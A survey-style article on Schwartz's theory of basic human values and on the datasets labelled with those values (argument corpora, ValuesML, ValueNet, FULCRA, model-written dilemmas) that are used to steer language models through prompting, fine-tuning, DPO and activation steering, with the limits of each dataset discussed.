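# Datasets labelled with Schwartz's values and their use in training and steering language models

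## Schwartz's theory of values and what it means to steer a model with it

The theory of basic human values describes what people treat as important in life. Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992. He sorted what people care about into ten broad motivations, or values (a 2012 revision has nineteen), and described which support one another and which conflict. Hundreds of studies have since related the ten values to people's attitudes, opinions and behaviour.

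In the 2020s, researchers began applying Schwartz's list of values to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They label arguments, everyday scenarios and model answers with these values, then use the labelled text to steer a model, which means making its output express chosen values. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, wanted to predict how people with given priorities would answer opinion surveys, because real surveys are slow and expensive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, were concerned with requests for advice. These often have no single correct answer, but the usual training methods give every user a model with the same leanings.

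### Ten values, or nineteen

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Security is a value, but keeping a particular job is too specific to be one. Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that each person holds many values and that people differ in how they rank them. He derives his list of values from three requirements that people face everywhere: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with others, and ensuring that groups survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because interactions and groups break down if everyone acts on every impulse.

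No test can prove that Schwartz's list of ten values is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added locally important values that they thought he might have missed, but these correlated with the existing ten as he expected, and no eleventh value emerged. The list is also descriptive. It includes both power and benevolence without treating either as better to want.

Here are the ten original values in the order in which they run round Schwartz's circle (universalism, at the end, adjoins self-direction, at the start), with the nineteen narrower ones beside them:

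| Higher-order group | Original value | What the person is after | In the refined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Stimulation |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
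| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal security; societal security |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back whatever would upset others or break norms | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity |
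| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) expanded the list from ten values to nineteen by asking which of the old definitions combined several goals. They compared each candidate split with maps of how people's ratings had clustered in 344 earlier samples from 83 countries, then wrote a new questionnaire and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer distinctions can matter a good deal. For example, the old security value combined societal and personal security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal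 security tended to see immigration as harmful, while caring about personal security made no difference.

Schwartz has always acknowledged that the choice of ten or nineteen values is somewhat arbitrary. He thinks of values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, that can be divided as finely as needed. Annotators of arguments have worked with 54 narrow values and with 20 categories, so two datasets "labelled with Schwartz's values" may use different sets of labels. Even converting nineteen labels back into ten requires deciding where some of them belong. Face was split from power, and humility was drawn from the questions that used to measure tradition, but in the 2012 data face fitted best with security and humility with conformity.

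### The circle

Two values are close together on the circle if a person can usually serve both with the same act, and far apart if serving one tends to obstruct the other. For example, defying a boss serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity.

Self-direction and security are five places apart on the circle of ten values, the greatest distance possible. When a town debates a night curfew, residents who put security first expect calmer streets, while those who put self-direction first object to others deciding when they may go out. Universalism and power are just as far apart. A landlord who could evict a poor family and let the flat for more has to choose between protecting the weak and getting richer. Schwartz (2022) lists the conflict between power and universalism among those that people experience nearly everywhere.

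Schwartz predicts from this arrangement that priorities for neighbouring values rise together and that priorities for opposite values trade off. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction by experiment in *Changing, priming, and acting on values*. An experiment of this kind is closer to steering a model than a survey would be. When they changed the importance people gave to one set of values, compatible values gained importance and incompatible ones lost it.

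The circle also predicts how values relate to other things, such as opinions. If an opinion correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should fall step by step in both directions round the circle, reaching its lowest point somewhere on the far side. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that agreement correlated with hedonism and universalism, and disagreement with conformity and tradition.

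The broad oppositions in Schwartz's circle hold up very well. Schwartz and colleagues (2012) recovered the four higher-order groups in all 15 of their samples, and in 80% of the samples at least 17 of the 19 values formed separate regions. Their respondents were mostly well educated and lived in fairly rich countries, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, have since found that the revised questionnaire measures the same 19 values and four groups among 9,590 Chinese respondents. The order of neighbouring values is less reliable. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues had no definitive explanation. They also warn that the gaps between values may be unequal, so the value drawn directly opposite another may not be the one it conflicts with most. Anyone who grades a model on how well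 it reproduces the circle should therefore give more weight to the oppositions than to the exact sequence.

### From questionnaire to value profile

Most studies measure a person's priorities with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person in one or two sentences, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One item, for example, describes a man who cares about deciding for himself how to live, and a high rating counts towards self-direction in action. In Schwartz's older survey, respondents instead rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the PVQ assumes people who have never spelled out their own values can still recognise someone who shares them.

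The 57-item version has three items for each of the nineteen values, and the average of the three is the raw score. Researchers then usually centre the scores. They take the respondent's average over all the items and subtract it from each value's score:

$$u_v = \bar{r}_v - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}_v$ is the average rating for value $v$ and $\bar{r}$ the average of everything the person rated. Suppose Ana scores 5.5 on self-direction and 4.0 on security, with an overall average of 4.7, and Ben scores 4.0 and 2.5 with an overall average of 3.2. Both come out at +0.8 for self-direction and −0.7 for security. The full set of such numbers is a value profile, and on these two values Ana and Ben have the same one.

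Schwartz centres scores because behaviour depends on trade-offs, so a value's rank among the person's other values matters. Centring also corrects for people who tend to give high ratings whatever the question. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, are less sure that a person's average rating is noise. Someone who rates everything low may really care less about guiding principles than someone who rates everything high, and centring erases that difference between Ben and Ana. It also changes how the trade-offs look. In the raw scores of five samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive. People who rate universalism highly generally rate power lower than their other values, but not near zero, so the opposition on the circle is mostly about relative priorities.

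Researchers who steer models face the same choice between raw and centred scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use centred profiles, in which a negative score marks a value the user ranks below their own average. Kang and colleagues give their models targets on the original scale of 1 to 6. If training raised a model's endorsement of every portrait by the same amount, its raw score on the target value would rise, but its centred profile would stay the same. Such a model seems to have become more agreeable without changing its priorities.

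### Labelling text

A questionnaire gives numbers about a respondent. To train a model one mostly needs text, so somebody has to decide which values a text touches, and "touches" is ambiguous. Take the invented sentence "Mara reported her brother's tax fraud to the police." An annotator who gives relevance labels marks conformity and benevolence, because obedience to the law and the welfare of a close relative are both at stake. An annotator who gives polarity labels goes further and marks the act as upholding conformity and violating benevolence. (Someone could object that turning him in was the kinder thing to do in the long run. Polarity labels invite that sort of dispute, which is one reason to settle for relevance.)

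Kang and colleagues trained on arguments labelled for relevance, with 1 if a value appears in the argument's premise and 0 if it does not. These labels don't record whether the argument supports or opposes the value, but this probably does limited harm, since people who bring up a value in an argument are usually in favour of it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh score a user's question for its relevance to each value (0, 0.5 or 1), which is not a problem because a question need not take a side. Relevance labels are riskier for stories and descriptions of actions, which can involve a value by showing someone violate it. A model that learns to produce more text labelled "benevolence" might learn to write about betrayed brothers.

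Researchers also build value detectors, which are trained classifiers or prompted models that identify the values a text expresses. The usual measure of a detector's performance is its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose people marked tradition in 60 texts, and the detector flags 50 texts, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30/50 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the marked texts that it found, is 30/60 = 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, here about 0.55. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so flagging every text does not produce a good score.

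F1 treats the human labels as the truth. Whether the humans agree with each other is a separate matter, and the common measure for that is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

with $p_o$ the observed rate of agreement between two annotators and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most for values that seldom come up. Imagine two annotators who each mark hedonism in 50 of 1,000 texts, and who coincide on only 15 of them. They agree on 930 texts, which sounds excellent, but chance would already give them about 905, and kappa is only 0.26.

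### Four ways to steer

Prompting is the steering method that requires the fewest resources. The user or developer lists in the model's instructions the values the answer should favour, often with a definition of each, without changing the model itself. The instructions can contain a whole value profile or only the few values relevant to the question.

Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on chosen examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones. The added weights form two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. They are small enough that one can keep a separate set for each value.

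Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to keep the new version from changing too much. DPO defines the training objective, so it combines easily with LoRA, which determines which weights training may change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use DPO to train one LoRA add-on per value.

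Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on many contrastive pairs, each with two answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one not. They subtract the average activations for the answers that don't express the value from the average for those that do. The result is a steering vector, which they add to the activations at a chosen strength during generation.

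DPO and activation steering both depend on which answer is paired with the one that expresses the value. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), which also tests whether activations follow Schwartz's circle, uses a neutral answer, not one that rejects the value. Its vectors therefore capture the difference between expressing a value and leaving it out. Using an answer that rejects the value would give a different contrast, and quite possibly a different direction.

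### What it would take for steering to carry over

Schwartz defined values as goals that hold across situations. By that standard, a model that shows a new priority only on the material it trained on has learned something narrower than a value. It therefore matters how far the change extends beyond that material.

The smallest step is to change the wording or format of the questions. In one of Kang and colleagues' two training exercises, the model chooses among the PVQ's six answer options. If it then does well on the PVQ, it may have learned either priorities or which option to tick. Rephrased or open-ended questions help to distinguish these possibilities.

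Applying a steered model to a new kind of task is a harder test. Kang and colleagues train on arguments and then test whether the model predicts everyday behaviour and opinions on political and social issues. Even a perfectly steered model should have limited success at this, because values explain only part of what people think. Across the samples of Schwartz and colleagues, the relevant values from the original ten explained 14.3% of the variation in how far people agreed that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the narrower values explained 16.5%.

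An off-target effect of steering is a change in anything besides the target value. For other values, Schwartz's circle indicates which changes to expect. A model steered towards universalism should give less weight to power, so a drop in power doesn't mean the intervention went wrong, but a rise in both would be unexpected. The circle doesn't indicate what to expect for fluency or safety, such as whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

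Steering a model is easiest when it gives a single answer right after the intervention. Twenty turns into a conversation, an instruction at the top of the prompt competes with everything the user and the model have written since, while altered weights, or a vector that the system adds at every step, still apply. This gives some reason to expect the methods' effects to weaken at different rates, though even an intervention that stays in place can come to influence the model's output less.

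The hardest step is probably getting from a model's statements to its decisions. A model can generate statements of devotion to the welfare of others and then allocate most of a budget to its own side. Research on people has the same problem. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues showed that the nineteen values predict beliefs, but they had no evidence yet about behaviour. The behaviour test of Kang and colleagues only partly solves the problem, since the model is given a description of an action and answers "agree" or "disagree", which is still a statement. A stricter test has the model allocate money or carry out an action itself.

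## Arguments and political texts labelled by people

Johannes Kiesel helped to build three corpora (collections of text) that people labelled by hand with Schwartz's values. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary et al., 2022) introduced Webis-ArgValues-22, which has 5,270 short arguments. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel et al., 2023) enlarged the collection to 9,324. The newest of the three, ValuesML, has 2,648 news articles and manifesto extracts in nine languages. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann et al., 2026) describes how it was made. The corpus is also called ValueEval'24, after the 2024 value-detection competition for which it was released.

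### Where the texts come from

Every entry in the two argument corpora has a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise, which is the arguer's reason for that stance. In one entry the conclusion is "We should adopt an austerity regime", the stance is "for", and the premise is that austerity will help reduce the country's deficit.

Kiesel and colleagues took 5,020 arguments, 95% of their corpus, from an earlier IBM dataset. For that dataset, crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) had written one argument for and one against a controversial proposal, with 71 proposals in all. Kiesel and colleagues kept only the arguments that at least half of the raters thought good enough to use in a speech. They collected the other 250 from an Indian website that prepares people for group discussions, the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and editorials on the news platform African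 Arguments. These were meant for testing whether a detector trained on American arguments also works on arguments from elsewhere, but they are too few to represent three regions.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues wanted more training data and more variety. They added 2,999 IBM arguments, 299 from the Indian site, and 1,098 from the Conference on the Future of Europe, an online forum where anyone could propose changes to the European Union and comment on others' proposals. They also extracted 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings, and 80 from *New York Times* editorials about the pandemic. The larger corpus omits the smaller one's 50 African arguments and 651 IBM arguments whose conclusions now belong to the test set.

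Arguments from IBM's crowdworkers still make up 79% of the 9,324 arguments. The training set contains only arguments from IBM, the European forum and the Indian site. The Chinese, Islamic and newspaper arguments, which include the most unusual material, are used only for validation and testing.

Scharfbillig and colleagues wanted text from ordinary political life, including the many sentences that don't argue for a position. A team at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, coordinated the work. For each of seven EU languages, the team drew 32,500 articles at random from an archive of online news, then narrowed them to about 600 on topics such as immigration and health. The coordinator for each language chose up to 300 of these that looked likely to express values. The procedure for Hebrew and Turkish was slightly different. The team also took 294 extracts from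 the manifestos of 70 parties. Choosing promising articles saved the experts' time, since earlier work suggests that only about a third of texts express any value, but it makes the corpus unsuitable for estimating how often news in general expresses values.

### Fifty-four values in twenty categories

ValuesML uses Schwartz's nineteen values as they stand. The argument corpora use a longer list, which Kiesel and colleagues made by comparing four value surveys with a sample of their arguments. They took 45 specific values from Schwartz's own survey and nine from the other three. Each begins with "be" or "have", so that it completes the phrase "it is good to". The 54 values fall into 20 categories, shown here with the nine additions in italics:

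| Category | Specific values |
|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | Be creative; be curious; have freedom of thought |
| Self-direction: action | Be choosing own goals; be independent; have freedom of action; *have privacy* |
| Stimulation | Have an exciting life; have a varied life; be daring |
| Hedonism | Have pleasure |
| Achievement | Be ambitious; have success; be capable; *be intellectual*; *be courageous* |
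| Power: dominance | Have influence; have the right to command |
| Power: resources | Have wealth |
| Face | Have social recognition; have a good reputation |
| Security: personal | Have good health; *have a comfortable life*; have a sense of belonging; be neat and tidy; have no debts |
| Security: societal | Have a safe country; have a stable society |
| Tradition | Be respecting traditions; be holding religious faith |
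| Conformity: rules | Be compliant; be self-disciplined; *be behaving properly* |
| Conformity: interpersonal | Be polite; be honoring elders |
| Humility | Be humble; have life accepted as is |
| Benevolence: caring | Be helpful; be honest; be forgiving; *have the own family secured*; *be loving* |
| Benevolence: dependability | Be responsible; have loyalty towards friends |
| Universalism: concern | Have equality; be just; have a world at peace |
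| Universalism: nature | Be protecting the environment; have harmony with nature; have a world of beauty |
| Universalism: tolerance | Be broadminded; have the wisdom to accept others |
| Universalism: objectivity | *Be logical*; *have an objective view* |

Universalism: objectivity is the only category with no counterpart among Schwartz's nineteen values. It contains two values, having an objective view and being logical, which Kiesel and colleagues concede don't follow directly from the universal needs behind Schwartz's list. They place the category between tolerance and self-direction in thought because they see it as combining looking outward with thinking freely. Both values are common in the 2023 corpus, where 13% of arguments appeal to having an objective view and 12% to being logical. Converting the 20 categories into Schwartz's ten values requires either dropping these labels or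 counting an appeal to evidence as universalism, alongside appeals on behalf of the poor and of nature.

The additions also change the meaning of the "security" label. Among the American arguments of 2022, the most frequent value under personal security is having a comfortable life (20% of arguments), followed by good health (12%). Many arguments labelled "security" are therefore about convenience and medicine, and a model trained on them may learn a milder version of the value than Schwartz intended.

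One of the Chinese arguments, for example, is that people should protect their privacy on the internet because fraudsters use leaked personal information to gain their victims' trust. Its three most specific labels are "have privacy", "have a stable society" and "be compliant". One level up, these become self-direction in action, societal security and conformity to rules. On Schwartz's original list they are self-direction, security and conformity. In his higher-order groups, self-direction belongs to openness to change, and the other two belong to conservation.

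Those two groups lie opposite each other on the circle of values, yet one sentence appeals to both. This makes sense, because an argument persuades more people if it gives them several reasons to agree. The labels don't record which reason matters most, but Kiesel and colleagues suggest ranking each argument's values as a later step.

### What annotators see and answer

Crowdworkers labelling the argument corpora see a short scenario in which someone argues for or against a conclusion by giving a premise. They answer a yes/no question about each of 54 values before moving to the next argument: "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" The proposed justification is "Because it is good to", followed by the value. According to the instructions, one to five values are typical and more than ten is too many.

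Three workers labelled each argument. After a trial round, Kiesel and colleagues chose 27 people for most of the work, and 13 of them returned for the 2023 corpus. In 2022, workers spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on an argument, or about three seconds per value. At that pace, they could notice that a premise about hospitals concerns health, but perhaps not consider whether it also concerns loyalty.

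The question is about justification, so a "yes" means that the value supports the arguer's position. This makes the labels narrower than relevance labels. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of someone who defends social media because it makes life easier, though it might make people less polite. A worker who follows the instructions marks the comfortable life but not politeness, even though politeness is also relevant. A zero can therefore mean either that a value is irrelevant or that the arguer is willing to sacrifice it, and the data don't distinguish the two.

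For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values. They learned the nineteen values from a guide and flashcards, then all practised on the same political speech. In the main task, they read whole texts, highlighted the passages that expressed a value and labelled each with that value. If several values seemed possible, they were to choose the one expressed most directly. For example, a policy presented as ensuring freedom and democracy expresses universalism.

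They also marked whether the passage presents the value as attained, constrained or undecided. "Attained" covers anything that at least partly fulfils the value, and "constrained" covers anything that threatens or thwarts it. If a writer describes the same policy as a danger to public safety, the label is "security, constrained". The released table has one row per sentence and 38 label columns, two for each value, and an undecided label appears as 0.5.

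Unlike polarity labels, these markings describe the situation in the text, which may differ from the writer's attitude to the value. A politician who warns that burglaries are rising presents security as constrained, but presumably cares about it. Security is the only one of the original ten values that appears more often as constrained than as attained. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that political writers tend to invoke it through threats. They considered marking whether a text frames a value positively or negatively, but found in a pilot that attainment was more informative.

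### How far the annotators agree

Both projects measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works with any number of annotators:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. The scale is the same as for kappa, and researchers often ask for at least 0.667.

Kiesel and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.49 across the 54 values, and attribute most of the disagreement to workers having to judge so many values at once. They combined each set of three answers into one label using MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the answers accordingly. They then removed values by hand from the 48 arguments that still had more than ten. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues merged their new labels in the same way and give no separate agreement figure. They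 checked 727 arguments themselves, including all the religious and newspaper ones, whose conclusions often mention values too and had confused some workers.

Annotator agreement (alpha) for ValuesML is 0.546 on the ten original values and 0.486 on the finer list of nineteen. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) lists 0.546 beside the frequencies of all nineteen values, so readers could easily mistake it for agreement on the nineteen. Agreement on the nineteen values differs greatly by language, with an alpha of 0.680 for the Greek annotators and 0.340 for the German ones.

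Even these figures probably overstate how much the annotators agreed, because Scharfbillig and colleagues compared labels only where two people had highlighted passages that shared at least half their words. If one annotator found a value in a sentence and the other found none, the disagreement didn't count. The crowdworkers' figure of 0.49, by contrast, covers every argument and every value, so its closeness to the experts' 0.486 doesn't show that expertise is useless.

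In one case, two annotators disagreed about a sentence on recruiting more qualified school-bus drivers so that children get to school safely. One chose universalism (concern for others) and the other chose societal security. Both readings seem reasonable. When annotators disagreed, a third expert, the curator, consulted the guidelines and earlier decisions, then picked a label or discarded the annotation. These rulings make the published labels more consistent than the annotators' original choices. About 12% of the texts had only one annotator.

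The labels do seem to make sense in aggregate. Scharfbillig and colleagues applied the competition's winning detector, which was trained on ValuesML, to party manifestos from seven countries. Conservative parties scored highest on tradition, ecological parties on nature, and liberal parties on self-direction. Someone training a model can probably rely more on a few thousand such labels together than on any single one.

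### Common and rare values

People who argue about public policy appeal to some values far more than others. In the 2023 argument corpus, 24% of arguments appeal to being just, 19% to having a stable society and 18% to having a safe country. Only 3% appeal to pleasure, the single value under hedonism, and 0.4% (fewer than 40 arguments) to loyalty towards friends. Values also vary by source. Good health appears in 28% of the *New York Times* arguments, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues took from editorials about the pandemic.

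The values are even more unevenly represented in ValuesML. Societal security appears in 8.6% of its sentences, hedonism in 0.8% and humility in 0.2%. Humility appears in only about 150 sentences across all nine languages, and one team in the 2024 competition ignored it. Around 40 of the sentences written in English are labelled with hedonism.

The share of sentences that express any value also varies, from 30% in French to 86% in Hebrew. Journalists and parties may write differently in the two languages, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Scharfbillig and colleagues also mention media coverage and the annotators' own sensitivity as possible causes. Anyone using these labels to compare countries would first have to separate these causes.

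Rare values tend to appear in sentences about a particular subject. In ValuesML, a sentence that expresses hedonism is 2.4 times as likely as the average sentence to express tradition, although the two values are as far apart as possible on Schwartz's circle. The overlap comes from sentences about festivals and national celebrations. A model trained on these sentences to express hedonism might well learn to write about public holidays.

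### Languages, regions and genres

Both argument corpora are entirely in English, but some of the arguments were translated from other languages. Kiesel and colleagues translated the Zhihu arguments by hand, starting from a machine translation. The Islamic texts were translated from Arabic into Farsi and then into English, and crowdworkers in the United States judged which values they appealed to. All the annotators had a Western background, and Kiesel and colleagues warn that such annotators may misread values implied by writers from other cultures.

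ValuesML covers Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The release also includes all 74,231 sentences in English, with the Hebrew translated by Google's translation service and the other languages by DeepL. About 14% of the sentences (10,305) were originally in English. The annotators labelled the originals, so if a translation replaces a loaded word with a more neutral one, the English sentence keeps a label that an English reader might not give it.

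The corpus contains only political texts from Europe, Israel, Turkey and the United States, and the American texts are all manifestos. Scharfbillig and colleagues point out that the arts, sport and personal relationships are underrepresented. One would expect to find more pleasure, excitement and loyalty between friends in texts on these topics. None of the three corpora contains conversations between users and chatbots.

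### What a trainer can and cannot do with the labels

The simplest use of the argument corpora is to collect premises that appeal to a target value and train a model to produce more like them, as Kang and colleagues did. The IBM part has about a hundred premises for each conclusion, so a trainer could also make rough contrastive pairs by matching two premises that take the same stance, one appealing to security and one not. The two would differ in other ways, such as how well the crowdworker wrote, and a model might learn those differences too.

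The labels don't identify an argument's position. Being just is a reason against torturing rapists in one argument and against ending economic sanctions in another, but many people would appeal to justice to argue the opposite in both cases. The labels also don't reveal a writer's value profile, because IBM's crowdworkers wrote arguments for and against the same proposal, whether or not they held those views. A model trained on such text may learn to argue from security without learning to choose it over self-direction when the two conflict.

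ValuesML also lets a trainer select only the sentences that present a value as attained. Many of the sentences that present a value as constrained are complaints by people who want more of it, so it would be a mistake to use them as examples of rejecting the value. A trainer who needs text that rejects security would have to write it or find it elsewhere.

The record for *Webis-ArgValues-22* (2022) lists a CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt the data if they give credit and share the result on the same terms, but it bans commercial use of the African arguments. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a study of how people differ over these labels, lists the same licence for the 2023 corpus. However, it gives that corpus's size as 5,270 arguments, which is the size of the older one, so the terms are worth checking at the source. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues published,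 they were still seeking permission for the *New York Times* arguments and supplied a program that extracts them from an internet archive.

ValuesML is much more restricted, because the news articles may belong to their publishers. According to the record for *Touché24-ValueEval* (2024), users must request access, may not pass on any part of the data, and may use it only for scientific research on detecting human values. That clearly covers training a detector, but probably not fine-tuning a chatbot to express a value, even in a university. However, Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues (2024) published the annotation guidelines, in *Values in News and Political Manifestos*, under a licence that requires only credit (CC BY 4.0), so another team could apply the same method to text it is allowed to share.

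## Scenarios, model answers and machine-made datasets

The argument corpora show which values people appeal to when they debate public policy. Chatbot users mostly write about other things, such as a quarrel at work, a sister who needs help, or a request that a model should perhaps refuse. Researchers have therefore also labelled short descriptions of what people do (ValueNet) and language models' answers to dangerous questions (FULCRA). Language models did much of the writing or labelling for three resources from 2026.

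### Everyday actions

For ValueNet, published in 2022, Liang Qiu and colleagues took 21,374 short scenarios from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms people apply to them. Each entry pairs a scenario with one of Schwartz's ten original values, and crowdworkers marked the pairing as positive, negative or unrelated. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an entry in which Myles wants to impress his parents in a baseball game, which is labelled positive for achievement.

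These are polarity labels, which the argument corpora lack. A trainer who needs text that goes against security can select the scenarios marked negative for it. The "unrelated" label separates irrelevant values from sacrificed ones, whereas a zero in the argument corpora could mean either.

However, most scenarios are labelled for only one value, since Kim and colleagues count about 17,000 different texts among the 21,000 entries. Suppose Myles had skipped his sister's wedding to play. The entry for achievement could still be positive, and unless another entry covered benevolence, the data would not record that he had let his sister down. Schwartz's theory is largely about such trade-offs, so this is a drawback for anyone who wants to teach them to a model.

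Qiu and colleagues intended ValueNet to help dialogue systems, programs that hold conversations, give replies that follow a set of values. But its labelled sentences, such as the one about Myles, aren't replies in a conversation. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that the labelled human text in earlier value datasets doesn't capture how models behave, and that everyday topics leave out the situations that matter most for safety.

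### Answers to dangerous questions

Yao and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia, built FULCRA by labelling about 5,000 model-written answers, two for each of 2,500 questions. The questions and answers come from BeaverTails, a safety dataset with answers from various open models. Most of the questions come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into a harmful answer. The sample covers every type of risk that BeaverTails lists.

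Each answer has a vector of ten numbers, one per value. A value gets +1 if the answer clearly supports it, −1 if the answer opposes or undermines it, and 0 if there is no obvious connection. One of the questions asks how much hitmen cost. One model replied that hiring a hitman is illegal and turned to helping anyone in danger, while another quoted a range of prices. In the order of Schwartz's circle, starting from self-direction, their vectors are:

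$$\text{warning: } (0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,+1,\,+1,\,0,\,+1,\,0)$$

$$\text{prices: } (0,\,0,\,0,\,+1,\,0,\,-1,\,-1,\,0,\,0,\,0)$$

The warning is labelled as supporting security, conformity and benevolence. The price list is labelled as opposing security and conformity but supporting achievement, apparently because the model completed the task it was given. Answers throughout FULCRA are very often labelled as supporting achievement, more often than the socially focused values. Counting task completion as achievement stretches Schwartz's definition, which is personal success by society's standards. A model that learned achievement from these labels might simply learn to comply with every request.

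GPT-4 did most of the labelling. Yao and colleagues had it judge 58 specific value items, which are easier to understand than the ten broad values, and then converted the results. They used five different prompts:

- one asked for all the relevant items at once;
- one split the items into two sets;
- one went through them one by one;
- one told GPT-4 to act as a sociologist and psychologist who knew Schwartz's theory;
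- one changed the order of the items.

The most common of the five labels won. If the five runs disagreed too much about an answer, three people with master's degrees in psychology looked at the combined labels and corrected them. (The 2023 preprint is confusing on this point. Its formula for consistency gives 0 when all five runs agree and rises as they diverge, yet the text says that people reviewed the answers scoring below 0.6. Presumably this is a slip, because otherwise they would have reviewed the easy cases.)

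To check the labels, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 and the three people label 200 answers from scratch. Across its five prompts, GPT-4 agreed with itself at least about as well as the people agreed with one another, at around 0.72 for the ten values and 0.65 for the 58 items. GPT-4 was therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong, since all five prompts could produce the same mistake.

The annotators agreed with one another much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are valid, but the annotators may also have agreed more because they started from the same labels and left most of them unchanged.

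The choice of questions limits what models can learn from the labels. Safe answers in FULCRA mostly support security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, unsafe ones usually oppose them, and hedonism and stimulation seldom come up. This suits the aims of Yao and colleagues, who wanted to describe safety risks in terms of values and to train models towards a chosen vector, as their fine-tuning method BaseAlign does. The dataset is less suitable for personalisation, because an answer labelled −1 for security is often harmful, such as a price list for hitmen, and a user with a low score for security presumably still doesn't want that.

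### Dilemmas with two defensible sides

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini to write questions that people with different values could reasonably answer differently. They chose 132 of the 171 possible pairs among the nineteen refined values, always pairing values from different higher-order groups. The models wrote about a dozen scenarios for each pair, 1,501 in all. Each scenario is a first-person story that ends with an open request for advice, and it comes with two short responses, one for each value.

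In one scenario, the organiser of a coastal town's summer festival can book a night-time show by elite wingfoil athletes, with music and lights on the water. The organiser used to kitesurf and misses it. But the bay is next to a seagrass restoration site and a sandbar where terns roost, and the support boats and lights could undo years of work. The conflict appears to be between the values of stimulation and nature.

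Three models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) judged each scenario. They checked that it contained a request for advice, that its two sides really conflicted, that both were about equally defensible, and that neither was more persuasively worded. They also labelled each side with one primary value and up to four secondary ones. A majority vote gave each value a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Poole and Jahanbakhsh discarded a scenario if either side did not clearly express its intended value.

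They then made contrastive pairs from the scenarios. For each target value, they chose scenarios in which exactly one side scored 1 for that value and used the other side as the negative answer, which gave about 137 pairs per value. The negative answer argues for a different value, so a model trained on the festival scenario would learn to prefer excitement to protecting seagrass.

The two main values in a scenario always come from different groups, so stimulation is often set against values from conservation or self-transcendence but never deliberately against self-direction. If training on these pairs raises stimulation and lowers conformity, the model may have learned that trade-off from how the pairs were chosen, which complicates tests of whether a steered model follows Schwartz's circle.

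### Tensions in real requests

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also examined how often people bring such conflicts to chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini label 10,000 opening messages in English from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model classified 92 as requests for personal advice, and 23 of those as containing a value tension.

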